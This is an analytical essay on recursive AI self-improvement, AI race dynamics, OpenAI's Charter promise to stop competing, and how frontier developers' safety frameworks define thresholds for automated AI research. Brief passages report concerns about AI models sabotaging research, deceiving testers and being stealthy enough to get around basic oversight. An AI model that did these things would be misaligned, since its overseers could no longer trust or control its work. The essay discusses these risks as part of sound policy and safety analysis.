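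Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent per point. But they think the return is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A more alarming paper, by better-known authors, came out the same month. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Olson (2026) reported on it for Axios on 28 September in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary on the website of the research organisation GovAI, stresses that developers can copy AI systems. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and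 automation could add the equivalent of millions.

The Chinese journalist 董 reports in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that the paper takes central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three areas of AI research. If AI took over all of the research and r stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

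Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the value of r. If r is 1.9 instead of 1, the gain that Cunningham and colleagues require falls from 15 per cent per index point to about 8. That is slightly below the 9 per cent implied by the Anthropic survey, so the same evidence would suggest that the acceleration has already begun. The comparison is rough because the papers may count research effort differently and the 9 per cent is probably too high. Still, a developer that wanted to tie a promise to self-sustaining acceleration would first have to choose a value for r.

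According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the Hinton paper acknowledges that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion. It warns that if one happened, capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt, for example to AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks. It also warns that people could lose oversight of automated research, and that a company or state could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage.

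*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the economic loop. In its simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other research sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Basil Halperin also co-wrote Cunningham's paper. The two papers are compatible because the simulation starts from full automation of software research, while the calculation with Cunningham concerns whether AI's present contribution is enough.

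### The sceptics

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued in a 2014 blog post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, that there would be no sudden explosion because building a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. In the growth model this means an r below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last even if AI does all the work. There were no measurements of AI research at the time to check his argument against. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 in the Hinton paper contradicts him if it is right and continues to hold. The estimate of about 1 does not settle the question.

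Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a current AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can't reach high into the tree. The robot clears the low branches quickly, which looks impressive, but people still have to climb for the rest. If this is right, a burst of improvements made by AI is poor evidence that another will follow.

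Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, accepts that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive but doubts that the gain is enough to speed up progress greatly. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI rapidly improving at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, but not improving much at work that needs judgement. That would weaken forecasts of sudden economic change, but it would do less to ease concerns about cyberattacks, because software is one of the areas they expect to accelerate.

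More data may not end the dispute. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works and so may interpret the same measurements differently. This may make an intelligence explosion hard to detect in advance or to rule out. A promise to act once the evidence is conclusive could therefore take effect too late.

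### A model of the race

If a small lead can become a decisive one, being first is very valuable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) cites Good for the idea that the first true AI would be extremely powerful, and bases a game-theoretic model on that idea.

In the game, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team draws a random capability c, from 0 to a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

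A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can gain more by skimping on safety than it could from skill.

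Suppose two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and have chosen the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway and now runs an extra risk of ε in those cases. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(2e). Neither team can then do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. With μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

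If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With any more safety than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to undercut the leader. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
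|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

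Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by the effect of information in their 2013 game. The game is always safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't see that a small cut in safety would win the race. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' can raise or lower the danger, depending on the level of enmity. Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers at the time were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish their test scores, which moves them towards the last column.

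This result is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to disclose more, because a company that reports its progress to the public also reports it to its rivals. But the information in the game is about capability, and teams have no way to check each other's safety. An embedded evaluator who confirmed that a company had run its safety tests, without revealing how capable its next model was, would provide a different kind of information. The paper also notes that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

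The game has one round and one winner, and no regulators, customers or courts, so its percentages are not forecasts for real companies. It is more useful for showing the direction of a change's effect.

### How promises could help

Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might agree to leave the equilibrium, but they don't work out what an agreement would be worth. This can be calculated from their payoffs. If the two ignorant teams race, with μ and e both equal to 1, each wins half the time and its AI works half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both promise complete safety and keep the promise, that rises to 0.5.

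Both teams prefer an agreement to a race, but each can do slightly better by cheating a little. If one team keeps its promise, the other does best by cutting its safety level to about 0.82. The cheating team then wins two-thirds of the time and expects about 0.54, while the honest team expects 0.33.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe responsible AI development as a collective action problem, a broad category that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety, even though customers, courts and regulators already give them some reasons to be careful.

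The paper lists five things that make cooperation more likely. Four are changes to the payoffs in the example: a higher payoff for mutual cooperation (0.5 in the example) or for being the only honest party (0.33), and a lower payoff for a race (0.25) or for cheating (0.54). The fifth is trust that the other side will cooperate.

A published promise can act on several of these at once. Rivals learn what to expect, and staff and customers can hold the company to its word. In the example, cheating gains only 0.04, so a modest penalty would deter it if someone always noticed. If outsiders caught one breach in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times as large. Promises that nobody can check are therefore weakest at deterring cheating, which is where promises could do the most good, judging by the model.

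The pressure that Askell and her co-authors described persists. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Pachocki's own company had just released a more powerful model. Employees of AI companies have described the pressure not to slow down alone in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark covers in *Import AI 467*.

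### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing. Such language can encourage developers to cut corners and states to see one another as threats, and so help to start a real race.

The game shows how talk could make a race worse, but not whether talk could start one, because its teams are racing from the outset. If hostile language raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk for two teams that knew each other's capabilities would rise from 42 to 67 per cent when μ is 1. Under full enmity, a leader with a real lead of 0.5 can keep its safety level at 0.5, but if a false rumour convinces it that its rival is only 0.1 behind, it will cut that level to 0.1.

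This is a good reason to be accurate about how close rivals are, but it's a weaker reason to avoid the subject. Companies that are competing will know it whatever anyone calls it, and they can't agree to stop cutting corners without admitting that they are tempted to. Askell and her co-authors recommended spreading accurate beliefs about the chances of cooperation, which would answer much of the objection.

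### Should the most cautious developer lead?

To a developer that races to keep somebody more careless from winning, a promise to slow down just hands victory to the wrong company.

In the game, if everyone knows all the capabilities, a leader takes complete precautions when its lead, Δ, is at least as large as e. If its lead is smaller, it cuts its safety to Δ/e, however responsible it considers itself. A team that believes a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster has an e close to 1. The team most convinced that only it can be trusted therefore has the highest e and the strongest reason to take risks.

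Suppose instead that one of two teams promises complete safety and always keeps the promise, with μ and e equal to 1 and all capabilities known. The rival can also win with complete safety if it is ahead, and if it is behind, it has to cut its safety only by the size of the gap. The average chance of disaster falls from 67 per cent to 17 per cent, but the team that made the promise never wins and its expected payoff falls to zero. A company with investors is unlikely to make that promise, even though it would make everyone safer.

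The calculation assumes a rival that wants to avoid a disaster and takes no more risk than it needs to. Against a rival that takes no precautions, the promise fails, because the careful team always loses and disaster is certain. A cautious team that was ahead could reduce the danger by giving up some of its own safety to beat such a rival. The argument for a cautious leader therefore depends on whether its rivals would stay reckless if the pressure eased, and companies have an obvious interest in believing that they would.

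## OpenAI's promise to stop competing, and other promises not to race

A developer that wants a careful company to build the most powerful AI could help a careful rival do it instead of trying to win the race itself. In 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, promised to do this under certain conditions.

### The Charter clause

The promise is part of the OpenAI Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It therefore promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before it does, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

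A promise to stop competing is less self-sacrificing than it sounds. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when two teams know each other's capabilities, the weaker one gains by withdrawing as long as it prefers a rival's success to a disaster. It would have lost anyway, and its withdrawal lets the leader take full precautions.

OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but left the details to case-by-case agreements. Even a rival that clearly met this condition therefore could not claim that OpenAI was bound to stop.

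Other terms are even vaguer. OpenAI did not say whose values a "value-aligned" project must share, or how much caution makes a project safety-conscious. "Stop competing" could mean that OpenAI stops training new models, or that it also stops selling the ones it has. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over computers and staff. In a 2023 post, OpenAI described the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety", which suggests something closer to sharing research.

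The Charter also doesn't specify who decides whether OpenAI should step aside for a rival. Since restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has been a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit foundation. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not its stockholders' financial interests. But OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who monitor the restructuring. If stepping aside doesn't count, the directors can weigh what it would cost investors. The foundation is supposed to judge independently, but the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) points out that nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

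### Staying at the front until it is time to stop

The Charter also includes a requirement that seems to conflict with this promise: OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI could compete until the last stage and then give way. A laboratory near the front would also have more to offer the leader than one far behind.

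Competing has made OpenAI's promise harder to keep, because the company has had to raise money from people who expect it to stay at the front. Not For Private Gain reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and that it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If OpenAI kept the promise now, shareholders would lose much of their investment, whereas a small non-profit would have lost its research programme.

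Pressure from investors began early. According to a New Yorker report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the 2019 negotiations over Microsoft's investment. The first was to preserve the clause. Altman agreed, but in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that it now included a provision allowing Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. Tech Brew attributes the account of Amodei's demand to his own notes, so it gives one side of a dispute between men who now run rival companies.

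Microsoft's veto did not cancel the clause, because OpenAI could still stop training models and send researchers to a rival without merging. But a merger is the most complete form of assistance, and Microsoft, an outside investor with its own commercial interests, could now forbid one.

In its 2023 post, OpenAI still presented the clause as one of three arrangements that gave it good incentives, along with a cap on investors' returns and control by the non-profit. The restructuring removed the cap and, according to Not For Private Gain, left the remaining safeguards notably weaker than the original ones.

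### Had the trigger been met by March 2026?

In March 2026 critics argued that OpenAI's promise now required it to stop competing. They pointed to Altman's public forecasts, which put AGI within about two years, and to rankings that placed rivals' models above OpenAI's. If AGI was that close and a safety-conscious company was ahead, the example in the Charter seemed to apply.

The forecasts do show that OpenAI can't dismiss the clause as a distant concern, and they have since become bolder. Not For Private Gain cites an August interview in which Altman predicted that OpenAI would have something in-house that he considered AGI before the end of 2026. This prediction shortens the timeline, but it also weakens the argument, because the clause applies only if another project is about to reach AGI before OpenAI, and Altman expected his own company to get there within months. He may also be using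 a looser definition of AGI than the Charter's.

A model ranking is poor evidence of which company is closest to AGI. It compares only released models, so it leaves out those still being tested, and it doesn't show how far any company is from AGI. The Charter's definition requires a system that can do most paid work without supervision, and a model can give the best answers to test questions without being able to do that.

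The example of a better-than-even chance also makes it hardest to say whom OpenAI should assist in a close race, which is what the clause is meant to prevent. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals are equally advanced, and there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI will prove feasible within two years. If it does, all three will probably build it at about the same time, so each has a close to 80 per cent chance of success and meets the condition. But each has only about a 27 per cent chance of being first. For one rival to have a better-than-even chance of being first, it would need a more than 62.5 per cent chance of beating the others if AGI proved feasible.

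Somebody also has to judge whether the leading project is value-aligned. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since former OpenAI staff founded it and it describes safety as its purpose. But OpenAI could object, because Altman has written that power over AI should not rest with "a small handful of companies", and he might think a more restrictive rival fails that test. Nothing in the Charter prevents him from judging a competitor by his own company's strategy.

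The March argument therefore did not show that OpenAI had broken its promise, but it gave OpenAI a good reason to say what would meet the condition.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April OpenAI published five principles under Altman's name: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves out the promise to stop competing without explaining why, and it does not mention the Charter.

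The nearest equivalent to the Charter's promise comes under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI would slow down together with other organisations and carry on afterwards, whereas under the Charter it would have given up its own attempt.

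Altman gives general reasons for changing OpenAI's principles. He says that the future is unpredictable, that OpenAI is "a much larger force in the world" than it was, and that it should update its positions as it learns. He recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and considers the worry misplaced in hindsight. The Decoder interprets the principle of adaptability as reserving OpenAI's right to change course.

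The rest of Altman's essay could support an argument against the clause, though he does not make that argument himself. He wants capable AI in as many hands as possible, and a merger of two leading developers would put more power in fewer hands. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, quotes a blog post from the same month in which Altman says AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. His remedy is for nobody to have the ring. He also promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, which is hard to reconcile with silently dropping the most unusual one.

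OpenAI may not have dropped the clause, despite some reports that it had. According to a subheading in Desmarais's article, OpenAI "will no longer step aside". But a copy of the Charter page from June 2026 still contained the clause, along with a statement that the Charter describes the principles "we use" to carry out the mission. In a policy agenda published that month, OpenAI (2026) stated that "five core principles" guide its work, and listed Altman's. In September, Not For Private Gain found the clause still in place.

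OpenAI therefore left the clause in place when it wrote a newer set of principles that omits it. It has neither broken the promise nor withdrawn it, and it may not be free to withdraw it. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring on several conditions, including that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). OpenAI signed a parallel agreement with California's attorney general (*Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). Not For Private Gain interprets the two agreements as requiring the company to adopt the Charter, and a table in its November update shows the stop-and-assist commitment surviving the restructuring along with the rest of the Charter.

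This gives some legal support to a promise that began as purely voluntary. The support is hard to use, however, because an attorney general would first have to show that a vague condition had been met. The Delaware announcement also identifies the Charter by its web page, so it is unclear whether an edited version would satisfy the condition. Even Not For Private Gain marks OpenAI as compliant on this point because the Charter is still posted. It has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual mission report that it remains committed to the clause, and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

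### What Anthropic said about speeding things up

Anthropic's early statements addressed the pace of AI progress but did not promise to stop competing. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to accelerate progress. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. By the time it began releasing Claude, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

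Anthropic gave up the chance to be early in a new market, which was real restraint. But it described only what it had done and what it preferred. It did not say it would never release the most capable model, or name any condition under which it would hold one back.

The dispute began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat competing models on most of the common tests. Some observers accused the company of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Defenders replied that Anthropic had never published such a promise.

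The defenders are right that Anthropic did not break a public commitment. If Amodei gave private assurances, outsiders can't check the wording, and "meaningfully" would leave room for a model that was only slightly better than GPT-4. But the lack of a public commitment is a poor defence against anyone who invested in the company or joined it because of what its leaders said in private, and Anthropic could have corrected a common belief among its supporters.

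### The race to the top

Amodei has publicly argued that Anthropic should compete at the frontier because it can start a "race to the top". If one company adopts a good safety practice and still succeeds commercially, he argues, its rivals will copy the practice because their staff and customers will ask why they haven't. The company has to be near the front for this to work, because few people compare an industry leader with a laboratory that has fallen behind. It also needs the most capable models to study their dangers. In its Charter, OpenAI had made a similar case for leadership.

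OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That timing is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove it, and there was also pressure from inside the companies. Saunders, who worked on safety research at OpenAI for three years, describes the discussion there in *Principles for the AGI Race*. An early draft of OpenAI's framework did not specify whether the company would release a model it knew was in the most dangerous category. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing such models unless it could reduce the risk, and the company added that commitment.

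Critics of the race to the top reply that rivals copy capabilities as well as safety practices. When Anthropic releases a better model, competitors learn that the improvement is possible and have a commercial reason to match it quickly. Saunders warns that a competitor close behind may owe much of its progress to copying the leader. If so, the leader creates some of the pressure it cites as a reason to go faster. Also, if a company that others treat as the model of caution loosens its safety rules, as Anthropic later did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, rivals can loosen theirs with less damage to their reputations.

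Saunders defines a company as racing when it justifies an otherwise harmful action by saying that the world is better off if it wins. By this definition, Anthropic is racing whenever it releases a model that it believes will speed up progress too much, even if its motives are good. He accepts that some Western laboratories would handle a dangerous technology more responsibly than others, but thinks the size of the difference is uncertain and could change.

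The race to the top is a sound strategy if safety practices spread at least as fast as the capabilities that a leader reveals, but nobody has measured whether they do. Anthropic can point to the published frameworks as evidence for its side. Any acceleration its models caused is hard to separate from what would have happened without them, so the company could easily overestimate the strategy's benefit.

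### Has any company stepped aside?

No AI company is publicly known to have stopped competing in order to help a safer rival. OpenAI came closest during its crisis of November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, who returned several days later. Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The idea made little progress.

The merger would have combined OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leader, Amodei, had fought hardest for the clause. But the board proposed it as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman, and there is no sign that the board believed Anthropic was about to build AGI. The episode shows that directors could consider a merger with a rival, but Altman's return within days shows how little power they had to carry out a plan that staff and investors opposed.

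Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was a smaller sacrifice and was not meant to benefit any particular rival. Individuals have gone further. Saunders mentions the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb, though the project continued without him.

Saunders calls the merge-and-assist clause "mostly" unrealistic. He thinks a laboratory in a race should write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop. One of his conditions is a lead so large that the laboratory no longer needs to hurry. OpenAI's clause applies when another laboratory is ahead, so a company that adopted both that condition and the clause would still have no instructions for a close race.

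### A clause that could work

Suppose that Calder, the invented company, wanted to make this kind of promise to an invented rival called Marlow. It might publish the following.

> If Marlow is at least six months ahead of us and more likely than not to build AGI within two years, we will stop training more capable models and lend Marlow half our computing power for safety research. Marlow will use its lead to delay its next model by three months. Assessors with access to both companies' unreleased models will decide every quarter whether the condition is met. Our investors have waived any right to prevent this.

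The six-month lead deals with several companies arriving at the same time, but it also means the clause does nothing in a close race. Access to unreleased models replaces public rankings. Naming Marlow in advance avoids an argument about values when Calder has most to lose, but Calder would need a way to remove Marlow from the agreement if Marlow became careless.

Calder also keeps its existing products. Saunders thinks it is unrealistic to expect a laboratory to shut down, and suggests that it make its current models more reliable instead of making models more intelligent. A company that can still earn money has less reason to look for a way out of its promise, and its staff would still have work to do.

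Marlow's obligation is the most important addition. OpenAI's Charter places no obligation on the project that receives its help. If OpenAI gave a rival its computers and the rival used them to go faster, there would be one fewer competitor but no extra time for safety. The benefit that the race model predicts depends on the leader using its larger lead to take precautions, so the leader has to agree to that beforehand.

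Even this version leaves out other companies. A third company three months behind Marlow would gain from the delay, so Marlow would have a strong reason to cancel it. Competition authorities might also object if two of the largest firms in a market agreed that one of them would stop developing new products. Calder and Marlow could ask for permission in advance and invite the third company to join. But then they would be negotiating an agreement for the whole industry, with Calder's promise to stop as only one part of it.

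## How companies define a dangerous level of AI self-improvement

If Calder and Marlow wanted the rest of their industry to join them, the companies would have to agree on when AI self-improvement becomes dangerous. Real developers judge this differently. Anthropic mainly looks at how fast AI capabilities are improving, OpenAI at how long a new generation of models takes to build, and Google DeepMind at both the pace of progress and whether AI could do the work of a research team. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and some of the twelve have no threshold for self-improvement.

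### The thresholds

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the threshold for automated R&D is reached if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also be reached by a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from AI R&D automation.

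Under Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration, progress in overall AI capabilities must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed.

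Doubling the rate of progress squares the annual gain. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, two years of progress happen in one, so the gain is 81-fold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The "lagging indicator" is that, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, perhaps only four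 weeks.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't explain how a superhuman research scientist would differ from today's models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the definitions may soon change.

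Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and, as a result, progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework doesn't say how much is substantial. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at roughly the same cost. "Any team" could mean a single team or every team, and a model would be able to replace a single team much sooner than every team.

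Meta and xAI set no threshold for AI R&D in the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, xAI relied on a test of whether a model lies, which doesn't measure whether the model can do research.

| Policy | Threshold | What has to happen | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
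| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Automated R&D, by replacement | Models can replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | The whole research staff |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Automated R&D, by acceleration | Capabilities improve twice as fast as without significant AI help | Multiple of past progress |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineer | One assistant per researcher |
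| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists | Comparison with a human scientist |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Critical, lagging indicator | A new generation takes a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Time per model generation |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Past progress, with no multiple |
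| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any capabilities team at similar cost | A research team |
| Meta (2025) | None for AI R&D | | |
| xAI (2025) | None for AI R&D | | |

A company would reach all of these thresholds at the same time only by coincidence. A developer whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's test for acceleration but fall far short of OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind could decide that the same doubling did or did not meet its own threshold.

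### How the definitions changed

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, set a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, but none for AI R&D. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced that threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests, because it had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't call for stronger safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI R&D, which Anthropic split into two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it dramatically accelerated AI progress.

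On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it introduced version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped this threshold, the ability to replace the most junior member of the research staff. The remaining threshold, the ability to replace the whole staff, is much harder to reach.

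Anthropic appears to have dropped its lower threshold just before reaching it, but it kept some of the early precautions that the threshold had triggered. The threshold mainly required Anthropic to explain how a model might sabotage its work and what it had done to prevent this. Anthropic had already promised to write such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The new policy also has a separate category for AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, which covers even moderately capable models.

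Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified the threshold in version 3.0, which had referred to AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic said it meant doubling the rate at which capabilities improve. Anthropic described the change as minor. However, the threshold would have been much easier to reach under the other reading, and the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers have reported would have exceeded it.

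The July 2026 change raised the threshold again. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that Calder's progress would fall to half its former pace without AI, and AI restores it to the old pace. AI has then doubled Calder's progress relative to what it would have been, but Calder is moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this case should not count, since the trend might continue instead of accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but it means a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

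The new baseline could instead lower the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that computing power and algorithms together had produced an average gain of about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Doubling that rate, so that two years' gains came in one, meant a gain of more than a thousandfold in a year. The current policy uses a ninefold gain only as an illustration, but if the real baseline is close to that, the doubled rate is now much lower than under the old definition.

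OpenAI made its highest threshold harder to reach. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, one example of fully autonomous AI research was a model that independently found and confirmed a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 version requires a superhuman scientist or a fivefold speed-up that lasts for months. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk. Its framework therefore no longer has a level for reporting that a model has become moderately good at AI research.

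Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, applied to a model that "could" significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The current one applies to a model that "has been used" to do so, and it omits the example. The new wording delays the trigger until the model has been used this way, even though a company can know what a model could do before relying on it. Without a number, however, Google DeepMind could choose to act on a much smaller acceleration.

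Version 3.1 added a lower level for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation to get around basic oversight. Some safeguards may therefore apply earlier, but the level is based on a model's ability to escape control, not its usefulness for research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement.

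### How a company decides whether a model has crossed

A developer usually begins by giving the model research tasks, such as making a program run faster. The result depends on how hard the testers try to get good work out of the model. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, which makes a model look weaker than it is. The choice of tasks can make a model look stronger than it is, because tasks that a computer can score have clear right answers, and much research doesn't. Once models pass a test easily, it can no longer rule out that they have reached the threshold, but passing doesn't prove that they have.

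For these reasons, in 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. This lets the company use better evidence as it becomes available, but also gives the people who assess the evidence more freedom to reach the answer they want.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that a model doesn't pass a critical level between two assessments. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. To judge how well a model can automate AI research, it may also use its own research speed as evidence. It considers its own experience a good guide because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into this automation than it does. When it tests whether a model could help build a weapon, however, it has to allow for attackers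 who try harder than its testers do.

Staff estimates are another source of evidence. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR collected these estimates through interviews and informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The estimates may be too high, because people who choose to use a new tool may be the ones it helps most, and they may count work they would not have done without it.

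Even an accurate productivity figure doesn't measure progress, since faster researchers still have to wait for chips. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic warns against confusing the two.

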